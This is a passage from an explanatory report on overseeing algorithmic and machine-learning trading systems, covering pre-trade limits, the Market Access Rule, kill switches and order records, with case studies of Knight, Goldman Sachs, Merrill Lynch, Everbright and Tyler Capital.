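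According to Borch's article, learned strategies both intensify and change the principal-agent problem, because people lack insight into how and why the system produces its rules. In the usual version of the problem, the agent knows something the principal doesn't. A manager who suspects a trader of being evasive can press harder or ask someone else on the desk. Neither helps if the engineer who built the system doesn't know why it sold.

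### A firm that trades only on learned strategies

Tyler Capital, the London firm that Min and Borch visited, chose to work this way. The firm began in 2003 and has traded only on machine learning since 2014. It uses its own money, mostly for high-frequency trading in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its trading system runs on a server inside the exchange's data center in Aurora, Illinois.

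Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, from the founder down, and found that the chief executive and the chief technology officer had played a key part in the change. The firm's traders no longer think up strategies for programmers to code, which removes a handover where errors can arise. But a learning system depends more on its data, and the firm has procedures to keep faulty data from distorting what the system learns. It also has measures to keep the system from manipulating the market.

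Staff can check the data before the system learns from it, and can watch for a forbidden pattern of orders, without being able to explain any particular trade. The firm has put much of its effort into knowing what the system is doing and being able to account for how staff run it. The firm stopped trading when a severed cable interfered with its monitoring, and once hired lawyers to question it in a mock lawsuit.

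Tyler Capital also has advantages that a large bank lacks. Min and Borch point out that the owners of small proprietary firms watch them closely because their own capital is at stake. With 50 people and one trading system, Tyler also has less room for rival teams or forgotten programs than a firm the size of Knight. Tyler's example shows that managers can run learned strategies carefully, but not that a bank with thousands of employees and dozens of vendors could do the same.

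### How much trading firms leave to AI

Most British financial firms are more cautious, at least with the newest kind of AI. The October 2026 survey asked about AI agents, software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. In 46% of firms, agents could act within set rules. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, or about two firms out of 105.

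No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to within a year. In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the *Financial Times*, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades on its own.

People no longer approve most trades. Borch cites estimates that fully automated algorithms send 99% of all orders in some markets. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the use of AI in autonomous trading is still limited. The two sets of figures are compatible because most trading algorithms follow written rules, and a firm probably wouldn't count them as AI agents. It might not count a specialized learned strategy like Tyler Capital's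 either, and the published percentages don't show how many firms trade on learned strategies.

Firms that won't let an AI agent trade may still run an order router all day after the programmer who wrote it has left. Their caution about agents is understandable, since agents are new and can do many more things than a router.

### Does anyone need the explanation?

People traded for centuries on judgments they couldn't put into words. A floor trader who sold because the shouting sounded nervous would have struggled to justify the decision to a compliance department. When traders do give reasons, they may be making them up afterwards. Even good explanations don't prevent losses. Nick Leeson could presumably have explained every one of his trades, and they still bankrupted Barings. One could therefore argue that it is unfair to expect software to provide explanations that firms never got from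 people. If a firm has tested a strategy thoroughly and limited its possible losses, perhaps it already knows enough.

For fast strategies in familiar markets, this is largely right. Min and Borch found that trading firms routinely test strategies on past data and increase the amounts they trade only gradually. A high-frequency firm also gets results very quickly. Suppose a strategy earns an average of $1 a trade, with a typical variation of $50 from one trade to the next. To be reasonably sure that the profit isn't luck, using the same two-standard-error test as for AXA Rosenberg's model, the firm needs

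2 × $50 / √n = $1

which makes n equal to 10,000. If the strategy makes 10,000 separate trades a day, one day is enough. A fault that cut the average profit by 20 cents would take 250,000 trades, or 25 days, to stand out. That assumes the trades are independent of each other, which they never quite are, but a few weeks is still far better than the 400 years in the earlier example. A firm that can discover its mistakes in a month has much less need to explain each decision.

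The argument is much weaker for a slow investment model, because a fault might not show up in its returns within anyone's career. It also fails when the harm doesn't reduce profits. Citadel's wrongly marked orders cost it nothing, and a strategy that had learned to spoof would easily pass a profitability test. In those cases someone has to look at what the system is doing, and often at why.

The comparison with human traders also has a limit. Someone trading by instinct makes perhaps a few hundred decisions a day and can feel uneasy when the market stops behaving as usual. Citigroup's trader found the mistaken order because a position on a screen looked wrong. Software has no such warning unless someone programs one. For example, a firm can make a learned strategy stop when prices or volumes move outside the range in its training data. The firm can do this without being able to explain the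 strategy, but the check won't catch an unusual combination of inputs that are each within the normal range.

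## Do pre-set limits contain an error nobody understands?

A pre-set limit works even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. One example is a learned strategy that stops when prices leave the range of its training data. Brokers put several kinds of limit between their trading algorithms and the exchanges, but each kind lets some errors through.

| Limit | What it checks | Where it sits | What gets past it |
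|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | Shares or notional value of one order | Where parent orders come in, and again after the router | Small orders that add up to a large one |
| Price band | Gap between an order's price and the market price | Before orders leave the firm | Too many shares at a sensible price |
| Duplicate orders | Resemblance to other recent orders | After the router | Repeats that differ slightly |
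| Message rate | Messages sent per second | At the last connection to the exchange | A single enormous order |
| Position | What one account holds, ideally including its open orders | Beside the router, with a feed of confirmations | Errors in other accounts |
| Firm-wide capital | The exposure of all desks together | In a central system that every desk reports to | Errors too small to threaten the firm |

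The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the Market Access Rule, mentions a typing error that shows why a firm needs more than one kind of pre-set limit. Someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, and the mistaken one is for fewer shares, so a limit on order size, whether in dollars or shares, would let the mistake through, but a price band would reject it.

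Knight's malfunctioning router would have got past several of these limits. Its trades averaged about 100 shares, worth roughly $1,700, so no sensible size limit would have stopped them. Knight's price band didn't cover these orders. The SEC points out that even if it had, a cap 9.5% beyond the best market price would not have stopped erroneous orders in stocks whose prices had moved by less than that.

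Duplicate orders are hard to define because a router that splits 1,000 shares into ten orders of 100 is supposed to send nearly identical orders. To reject an eleventh, a check needs the size of the parent order and a working count of the shares filled, and Power Peg no longer had such a count. A position limit suits this kind of error better because it measures the unwanted shares as they accumulate.

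### What the Market Access Rule requires

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative venue. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or that exceed suitable limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period. The broker must manage these financial controls itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

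Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without routing them through the broker's systems. When nobody checked these orders before they reached the exchange, the practice was called naked access. The SEC worried that a broker allowing this might not know what customers were doing in its name and would have no way to stop them.

Its case for automatic checks rests on speed. Suppose an algorithm malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the result is

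1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

of unwanted orders. A person watching a screen can't prevent that, so the check has to come before the order leaves. SEC staff later ruled out even a method called "chase and cancel", which sends a bad order to the exchange and a cancellation right behind it. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), they explained that the bad order might trade before the cancellation arrived.

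For the same reason, brokers have to count the orders they have sent as well as completed trades. One commenter had suggested blocking a customer only after its completed trades exceeded the limit, but by then thousands of other orders could be waiting at the exchanges, and all of them might fill. The SEC did allow brokers to discount waiting orders if a tested model showed that most would never trade.

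### Knight with a working limit

The 33 Account, where Knight's surplus shares collected, had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts both shares bought and shares sold short. Going over the limit had no automatic effect, but suppose it had instantly stopped the router.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short, or $6.65 billion together. If this built up evenly over 45 minutes, which is 2,700 seconds, the pace was

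$6.65 billion / 2,700 ≈ $2.46 million a second

and the account would have reached its limit in 0.8 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000 instead of more than $460 million. The real figure would probably have been lower still, because a position that small would hardly have moved prices.

The positions almost certainly didn't build up evenly. The rollback started Power Peg on seven more servers, so they probably grew more slowly before then. Customers' orders may also have arrived one by one, with only a single runaway order at first.

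| Assumption | Pace at the start | Time to reach $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Even build-up | $2.46 million a second | 0.8 seconds |
| Eight equally busy servers, only one faulty until a very early rollback | $0.31 million a second | 6.5 seconds |
| One runaway order making seven trades a second | $12,000 a second | Nearly 3 minutes |

A limit on the net position (purchases minus short sales) would have taken longer to trip. Knight's net position was only $350 million, so if it had built up evenly, it would have reached the limit in 15 seconds. If purchases and short sales had balanced, a net limit might not have tripped at all.

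These times assume that the account started the day empty, that all the surplus shares went into it and that the limit used current figures. The last assumption matters most, since Knight's monitoring tool ran late that morning. At the average pace, a limit using figures one minute old would have let through about $150 million of positions, for a loss of perhaps $10 million, still only about 2% of what Knight actually lost.

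A hard block on this account would also have had drawbacks. The account collected positions from several sources and may well have gone over $2 million on ordinary days, and each time the block would have halted a router that carried one percent or more of US share trading. On 1 August, the staff would still have had trouble working out where the positions came from, and they would have had to decide whether to turn the router back on while customers complained.

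### The blocks that Goldman Sachs lifted

Staff at the investment bank Goldman Sachs faced a decision like that on 20 August 2013. A Goldman program held the bank's own offers to trade options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. According to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, on the legal blog SEC Actions, the program was supposed to send an offer to an exchange only after a customer's order matched it. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error in new software turned the offers into live orders and priced every one at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

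Goldman had price bands, but they were much wider before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that bands like the daytime ones would have caught thousands of the orders.

Goldman's message-rate limits, which it called circuit breakers, did shut off outgoing orders when the rate got too high, but an employee in a monitoring unit called Mission Control lifted them. SEC Actions reports that this happened repeatedly before the open and for two minutes after it. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), Goldman had switched to the new software the day before without telling the unit, and the employee lifted the blocks without the options traders' authorization. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that he believed he had the authority and that no one objected.

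He was not the only one at fault. The SEC also found that Goldman hadn't properly circulated its policy on the circuit breakers and that the employees responsible for them didn't fully understand the policy. A tripped message-rate limit is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that a system is sending a lot of messages, and healthy systems do that on busy mornings too. Depending on the design, such a limit can also hold up cancellations of bad orders, in which case lifting it may be the right decision. To choose well, the employee needed to know what the messages were. The previous day's software change would have been an excellent clue, but nobody had told Mission Control about it.

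About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the open. Goldman's own limits failed to prevent a potential loss of $500 million. It lost only about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their obvious-error rules. Knight got much less help from the exchanges, since the NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks.

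Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticized Goldman's firm-wide capital limit, although the limit played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated how much capital it was using only every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the total for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders if it exceeded the limit. At its average pace, Knight built up $4.4 billion of positions in 30 minutes.

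### Limits that never tripped at Merrill Lynch

The broker Merrill Lynch had hard blocks on an order's share quantity, notional value and price, and on duplicate orders, but senior managers had set many of them too high to be effective, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. In July 2011, most orders from its institutional business could be worth up to $250 million, and their quantity limits ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares.

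Merrill Lynch set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). A trader could have placed a single order for about three months of the stock's trading volume without exceeding the limit.

The SEC counted at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014 when Merrill's mistaken orders disrupted the market. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company, and the price fell by more than 99% in less than two seconds. The order was about a thirteenth of the lowest limit on the number of shares, and it would have exceeded the $250 million limit only if the shares had cost more than $656 each.

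In September 2012, a customer asked Merrill to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco International over a day. A trader accidentally sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in under two seconds. The customer wanted 200,000 shares, so a lower limit on parent orders would have caught the mistake only by rejecting a legitimate request. A limit on child orders would have worked better, because spreading 200,000 shares over a day doesn't require sending them all at once.

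Merrill reviewed its controls periodically and concluded that they worked as expected. Each would presumably have rejected an order above its limit, but SEC Actions reports that the reviews never considered whether the limits were low enough to be useful. In a statement published by ICE, which owns the NYSE, exchanges found that between July 2011 and October 2014, some trading desks at one firm had set limits on order size and value that were too high to prevent mistakes "without additional erroneous order controls". This suggests that a high size limit can be acceptable if another control catches the mistakes.

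After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. In September 2016, it agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the largest penalty the SEC had imposed under the Market Access Rule.

### Choosing a limit and deciding when to lift it

The Market Access Rule doesn't specify what the right number was when the limit was cut from 25 million to 50,000. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* told brokers to study the Knight order partly because the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance on the rule. When SEC staff answered questions in 2014, they wrote that picking a dollar threshold "necessarily will require the exercise of reasonable business judgment" and that a broker should be able to show why it chose the figure and how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure.

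Brokers have good reason not to set limits very low, because they lose business when they reject good orders. One commenter on the proposed rule feared that checks for duplicates would block orders that weren't duplicates. The SEC allowed brokers some flexibility in designing the checks. In its own example of a cautious design, a broker may divide a customer's $1 million credit limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't move the unused part from one exchange to another. The broker will then refuse a customer who wants to buy $300,000 of shares on one exchange, even if the customer hasn't traded anywhere else.

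If limits are tight, staff can also learn to override them. Suppose Alder handles 20,000 customer orders a day and one in a million contains a serious mistake, which is an average of one every 50 trading days.

| | Tight limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good orders it rejects | 1% | 0.01% |
| Good orders rejected per day | 200 | 2 |
| Good orders rejected per serious mistake | 10,000 | 100 |
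| Checking time per day, at 3 minutes each | 10 hours | 6 minutes |

With the tight limit, an employee who lifts every block without looking will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. She will also save Alder ten hours of work a day, and her manager may well praise her for it until she lets a serious mistake through. With the looser limit, she has time to investigate each block. That limit will miss some smaller mistakes, but these usually cost less. This is a reasonable argument for somewhat loose limits, but it doesn't justify limits as loose as Merrill's, which let through orders that cut the price of a stock by 99%.

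A firm can get some of the benefits of both low and high limits by using two. A low soft block makes the trader look again, while a high hard block stops the rare order that can't be right. In London, Citigroup had only the soft block for whole baskets. The levels should also vary by stock, because 200,000 shares is an ordinary order in some companies and several days' trading in others.

A limit can block orders even when nobody understands the error, but the people who set it have to predict how large ordinary orders will get. Before they lift a block, they should be able to explain why it tripped, or at least describe accurately which orders will go out once it is lifted. If they can do neither, they can leave the system off and accept the lost business. Goldman's employee had that option and could have left the circuit breakers in place without knowing about axes or configuration errors.

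SEC staff let brokers change a credit or capital threshold after it has blocked an order. The broker has to consider whether the change suits the circumstances, follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists unreasonable pre-trade limits among the problems FINRA finds at firms. FINRA also expects firms to justify adjustments and reverse temporary ones. Forgetting to reverse them could gradually make a limit useless. If Alder doubled the pension fund's daily ceiling of 60,000 shares on five busy days and never changed it back, the ceiling would end up at 1.92 million.

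### Did mistakes become rarer?

The SEC predicted that price checks would lead to "fewer broken trades", meaning trades that an exchange later cancels as errors. Testing this would require comparable counts from before and after July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule. Knight, Goldman and Merrill all had accidents after that date, so the rule didn't end such errors, but nobody knows how many it prevented.

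The lawyers Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put fines under the rule at about $80 million over its first ten years. The fines don't show whether the limits work either, because a rise could mean that brokers were making more mistakes or that regulators were looking harder.

The evidence is better on how the checks affected ordinary trading. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Firms that quote prices then had more time to update them when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders and passed the savings on to other investors. The rule therefore seems to have made trading cheaper, but that doesn't show whether it made errors less common.

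Even a clear fall in broken trades would be hard to credit to the rule. In the years after the 2010 flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges also introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, clarified the rules for cancelling erroneous trades and banned stub quotes, the absurdly low or high prices that market makers posted when they didn't want to trade. Brokers' logs of rejected orders would be more useful if they recorded which rejected orders were mistakes and which were good orders that someone had to resend.

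## Do kill switches work?

An error that stays within every pre-trade limit continues until someone or something turns the system off, usually with a kill switch. The switch can't undo trades already made, and a person usually has to decide when to use it.

### Four levels of switch

Firms, brokers and exchanges can each stop a trading algorithm, but their switches reach different orders.

| Level | What it stops | Who or what triggers it | What it can't reach |
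|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | One algorithm | Its trader, or an automatic limit | The firm's other algorithms |
| Firm | All the firm's orders, or a chosen group | Whoever the firm authorizes | Trades already made |
| Broker | One client's orders through that broker | The broker's staff | The client's orders through other brokers |
| Exchange | One member's orders on that exchange | The member or the exchange, among others | The member's orders on other exchanges |

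The EU's RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2016) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that knowledge, it would have to cancel everything. Knight's staff were in that position at first because they couldn't tell which program was sending the unwanted orders.

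According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, a firm can have several switches and procedures instead of just one, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any group of them.

Brokers that give clients direct electronic access to exchanges must be able to stop those clients' orders. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for trading software, describes a switch that can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. The user must confirm the request first.

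*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill switch. They must use it when a member can't delete its own orders and asks the exchange to, when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after a suspension. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), which covers its BrokerTec venues, also lets a clearing house or a regulator start the process.

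RTS 6 deals with cancelling orders and shutting down an algorithm in separate articles, and a firm needs to do both. Cancelling orders alone would not have stopped Knight's router, which was trading about 1,480 times a second and would have replaced them almost at once.

### What the switch leaves behind

A kill switch cannot cancel an order that an exchange has already filled. If Knight had turned off its router after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up evenly. At its actual rate of loss, it would have lost about $100 million on them.

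A switch can even create a new risk. Suppose Alder owns 500,000 shares at $20, worth $10 million. As a hedge (a second position that gains when the first loses), it has sold index futures with a notional value of $10 million. If the shares and the futures both fall by 3%, Alder loses $300,000 on the shares and gains $300,000 on the futures.

Alder decides to close both positions in 50 steps. At each step, one program sells $200,000 of shares and another buys back one futures contract, also worth $200,000. After 20 steps, someone notices a fault in the share program and cancels its orders. The futures program runs on a different system and completes its remaining 30 steps.

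| | Shares owned | Futures sold | Effect of a 3% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| After 20 steps | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Share program stopped, futures program finishes | $6 million | $0 | $180,000 loss |
| Both programs stopped after 20 steps | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |

Stopping both programs would have kept Alder hedged, except perhaps for one half-finished step. But it would also have turned off a futures program that was working properly, and Alder would have had to find another way to sell the $6 million of shares it still wanted to sell.

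RTS 6 requires firms to prepare for this by having other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions, and by being able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. ESMA suggests gradual procedures for the same reason.

### Who may press it?

Knight's technology staff left the router running while they looked for the fault. According to the SEC, they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system, and they had reason to hesitate. Turning off a healthy router loses the firm business, upsets its customers and can be traced to the person who did it, whereas leaving a faulty one on for another five minutes can be explained as time spent looking for the cause. A written rule can remove some of that pressure, for example by telling staff to disconnect the router as soon as it has bought more shares than customers ordered, and to investigate afterwards.

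RTS 6 requires a policy on using the switch but leaves the firm to decide who may press it. Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does. Firms must also test their emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. Such tests might have helped Alder's engineer, who recognized a fault within a minute but couldn't reach anyone with the authority to stop it.

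Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team have to monitor it in real time. The trader probably knows the algorithm better and may recognize trouble sooner, but has more to lose by stopping it, perhaps including a bonus. Letting either use the kill switch without asking the other seems sensible, although it will lead to more unnecessary stops.

Before these rules existed, some firms counted on someone else to step in. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, part of the US central bank, studied the problem from 2010 to 2012. Its paper *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* noted that although "black boxes" traded with little human involvement, people still decided when to turn them on and off. It also warned that many errors might stay hidden because high-speed trading firms were often privately held and had no customers.

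In 2012 Chicago Fed researchers reported on interviews with more than 30 firms and professionals across the industry. IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012) reports that two of the four clearing brokers, two thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange had experienced at least one errant algorithm. Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders* reports that many firms relied on others in the chain to catch a runaway algorithm. Some put altered code into use within minutes.

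Exchanges couldn't always catch trading firms' errors. One exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices a lot, but not a firm that had gradually built up an excessive position, according to The Trade's *Fed fears increase in runaway algos*.

IR Impact says that Knight's failure prompted the study, but the concern wasn't just hindsight. The bank had already published *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) in March, five months before the failure. Errant algorithms were common among the firms interviewed, but the sample was small and the reported figures don't show how much harm the errors did.

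There seems to be no public count of how often firms use their kill switches. Min and Borch, who conducted their interviews from 2017 to 2020, call it "routine" for algorithmic trading firms to press the kill switch when they face excessive losses, but give no number.

Evidence about testing is just as thin. RTS 6 requires firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year, including their policy on using the switch. They must also check that the switch and other controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The firm's senior managers approve the resulting report, but RTS 6 doesn't require the firm to publish it, so outsiders can't tell how many switches fail these tests.

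### Tyler Capital's cut cables

In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading system. The network provider had laid the cables far apart so that if one failed, the other would still work. The trading system could keep running because it was inside the exchange's data center in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer watch its orders closely.

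After an automatic alert, the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had prepared. He tried the exchange's manual monitoring tool, but it was slightly slower than the lost connection, and he decided this was too slow for a learned strategy trading at high speed. He pressed the kill switch, and the firm withdrew from the market.

The network came back about twelve hours later. Staff checked the system, reconciled all the orders with extra care, and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. They also wrote a post-mortem that covered how well they had handled the incident.

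Min and Borch contrast this with the usual practice of stopping because of losses. A firm that has lost money still has to decide whether its algorithm is faulty or the losses are ordinary, and by then some of the harm has happened. It is usually easier for a firm to recognize that it can no longer monitor an algorithm. The firm can decide in advance how much it needs to see and how quickly, and stop if it can't see that much in time, without first finding a fault in the algorithm.

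A loss limit also depends on accurate information. If the figures are missing or late, as Knight's were, the firm may not know it has passed the limit. And some faults, such as Citadel's wrongly marked orders, never cause a trading loss.

But stopping whenever monitoring fails can be expensive. Suppose one of Alder's algorithms earns $5,000 an hour, so a twelve-hour stop costs $60,000. Suppose also that a serious fault occurs on one trading day in 1,250, or about once in five years, and would cost $20 million if nobody could see it. The average saving from stopping during the outage is

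$20 million / 1,250 = $16,000

which is much less than the $60,000 in lost profit. On these numbers, Alder would do better on average to keep trading.

Stopping makes more sense if a $20 million loss would destroy the firm, or if whatever cut the connection might also have damaged the trading system. A small firm trading its owners' money has good reason to be cautious.

The process at Tyler took almost 30 minutes, which Min and Borch acknowledge is slow compared with the speed of trading. They think most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million.

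### Everbright's two seconds

Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, stopped its system within about two minutes on 16 August 2013. By then it had mistakenly bought 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) of shares.

The firm was trading the shares held by an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange, to profit from small price differences. According to Peking University School of Economics' *光大乌龙指*, a trader who wanted to resend some orders asked a programmer how the "redo" button worked, and the programmer demonstrated by pressing it. The button should have placed orders for 24 stocks, but a programming error made it order 24 baskets of stocks, each worth about 1 billion yuan.

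The Everbright trader's limit for the day was 80 million yuan, but the check that should have enforced it failed. The system generated 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds, and the firm's orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, nearly 300 times the limit. These details come from Northwest Normal University's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case that reproduces statements by the firm and the China Securities Regulatory Commission. The main Shanghai share index rose 5.96% within three minutes, according to *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013).

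The CSRC blamed design defects and inadequate testing. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that the system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days and that the firm's internal risk controls had never covered the department running it.

Everbright said that at 11:07 the trader noticed the abnormal total and got a call from the exchange. The trader then cancelled orders in batches and shut down the program generating them. The headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) describes a cruder method. Both accounts could be true if staff cut the power after trying to cancel the orders.

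Either way, there was probably little left to cancel. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that each order was an instruction to trade immediately at the best five prices and cancel whatever remained. Most of the 16 billion yuan of orders that didn't trade had presumably been cancelled this way before anyone at Everbright reacted.

The exchange had traced the buying to Everbright by 11:06. It phoned the firm a minute later, but the managers it reached were either out of the office or didn't know enough to explain what was happening. The exchange didn't intervene, because every order met its rules and it couldn't easily tell a mistaken purchase from a large intentional one. Its monitoring system produces more than 100 alerts about abnormal trading on an average day. It also let the trades stand, citing a law against changing the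 results of trades made under its rules.

Everbright was therefore left with shares it had never wanted. An internal rule required staff to hedge after a system failure, and the trader began selling index futures before the lunch break. Over lunch, four managers, including the firm's president, agreed to sell more futures and to convert some of the shares into ETFs to sell. According to a CSRC statement in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, Everbright sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through ETFs that day and sold 7,130 futures contracts.

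Everbright didn't tell the public about the error until 14:19, according to the exchange. Its board secretary had already denied the rumors. The CSRC ruled that the afternoon's hedging was insider trading because Everbright had sold before other investors learned that its mistake had caused the morning's surge.

The CSRC confiscated the 87.21 million yuan profit from the hedging and fined the firm five times that amount, 523 million yuan in total. Shine's *Everbright slapped with record fine* reports that it also banned four executives from the industry for life. One of the four, trading department head Yang Jianbo, sued the CSRC. In Shine's *CSRC faces lawsuit to revoke penalty*, he says he had told officials at the exchange and at the CSRC's Shanghai office that he was going to hedge. He lost, and a higher court rejected his appeal, according to Shine's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright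 Securities executive against regulator*.

Yang had a reasonable case for hedging, because it was prudent and followed the firm's own rule. But telling officials didn't help the investors who bought from Everbright that afternoon. Everbright could have announced the mistake first and hedged afterwards, though it would probably have got worse prices. A firm's plan for stopping its algorithms should therefore cover what it will tell the market as well as how it will deal with leftover positions.

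### Should the trigger be automatic?

No human could have stopped Everbright's orders in time. If the orders were spread evenly over two seconds, they would have passed the trader's 80 million yuan limit in about seven milliseconds. Even the real-time alerts that RTS 6 now requires can come up to five seconds after an event, by which time all the orders would have been sent. The Chicago Fed (2012) thought every step of a trade should ideally have automated controls, with people overseeing the process.

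The main argument against automatic triggers is that they sometimes stop healthy algorithms. Suppose Alder stops an algorithm whenever it loses more than four standard deviations of its one-minute results in a single minute. If those results followed a bell curve with an average near zero, bad luck would cause a stop about once in 31,600 minutes, or once every 81 US trading days of 390 minutes each. If Alder runs 40 such algorithms, it can expect an unnecessary stop about every two trading days.

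Real markets make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so there would probably be more false stops than this. False stops would also tend to happen on turbulent days, when a broken hedge can cost the most and other firms may be stopping too.

This is a strong objection to tight loss triggers, but it applies less to triggers that count trades. An algorithm can lose money even when it is working properly, but a router should never buy 1,100 shares for a customer who ordered 1,000. RTS 6 requires a trading system to disable itself automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on. A well-chosen limit might have caught Power Peg, which averaged almost 18,900 executions for each customer order.

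It makes sense to stop trading automatically but leave the restart to a person, because restarting is seldom as urgent as stopping. That person still needs to know whether restarting is safe. The Goldman Sachs employee who lifted the message-rate limits did not know whether it was safe to do so.

### Turning the system back on

Stopping a system gives staff time to find the fault without losing more money. If Knight had disconnected its router first, uninstalling the new code wouldn't have caused any trades while the router was off. But the staff might then have believed they had fixed the problem and reconnected the router, with Power Peg ready to run on all eight servers.

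Tyler's staff knew they had stopped because of a cut cable, so they knew what had to happen before they could safely resume. But at noon, almost an hour after the orders, Everbright's managers could tell the exchange only that something might be wrong with their trading system.

Investigators later found that Everbright's programmers had changed the software four times between that evening and early the next morning, possibly to shift the blame to an outside supplier, according to Northwest Normal University's case study. The system could do no more harm while it was off, but the changes made the failure harder to investigate.

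## Do records, tests and reviews restore understanding?

Firms use records, tests and reviews to work out what their software did and what it will do next. Everbright, for example, would have preserved the evidence if it had kept a copy of its software where its programmers couldn't alter it. A practice restores understanding if it lets people explain something they couldn't explain before, and it matters most if they can do so in time to prevent harm. Few published cases meet both conditions.

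### What a record must hold

When Alder's router dropped an exchange at 10:40, the engineer was able to find the reason in the log the next day only because the log recorded more than orders.

| Record | What the engineer learns from it |
|---|---|
| Orders and confirmations | The router left the exchange at 10:40 and returned at 10:50 |
| Inputs | Confirmations were taking 53 milliseconds |
| Code version | That day's router dropped any exchange slower than a set threshold |
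| Parameters | The threshold was 50 milliseconds |
| Change history | Who chose 50, when, and the reason they gave |

If she had only the first row, she would know no more than the head trader had seen on her screen. The last row is the easiest for firms to neglect, because the router works well without it. But she could learn only from that row why the departed programmer chose 50 milliseconds and not 80.

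With the saved inputs, code and parameters, the engineer can rerun the decision, and the router drops the exchange again. When she changes 53 milliseconds to 49, the router keeps the exchange. This gives her direct evidence of the cause, which is better than a plausible reading of the code.

This also partly works on a learned strategy. Suppose one sold 500 shares at 11:02. An engineer can rerun the decision, changing one input at a time. If the strategy no longer sells when she removes a fall in the futures price, she knows it wouldn't have sold without that fall. As with Shapley values, she still can't tell whether the pattern will hold next month. She can't rerun the decision at all if the firm retrains the model every night and overwrites the old one.

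### A name on every order

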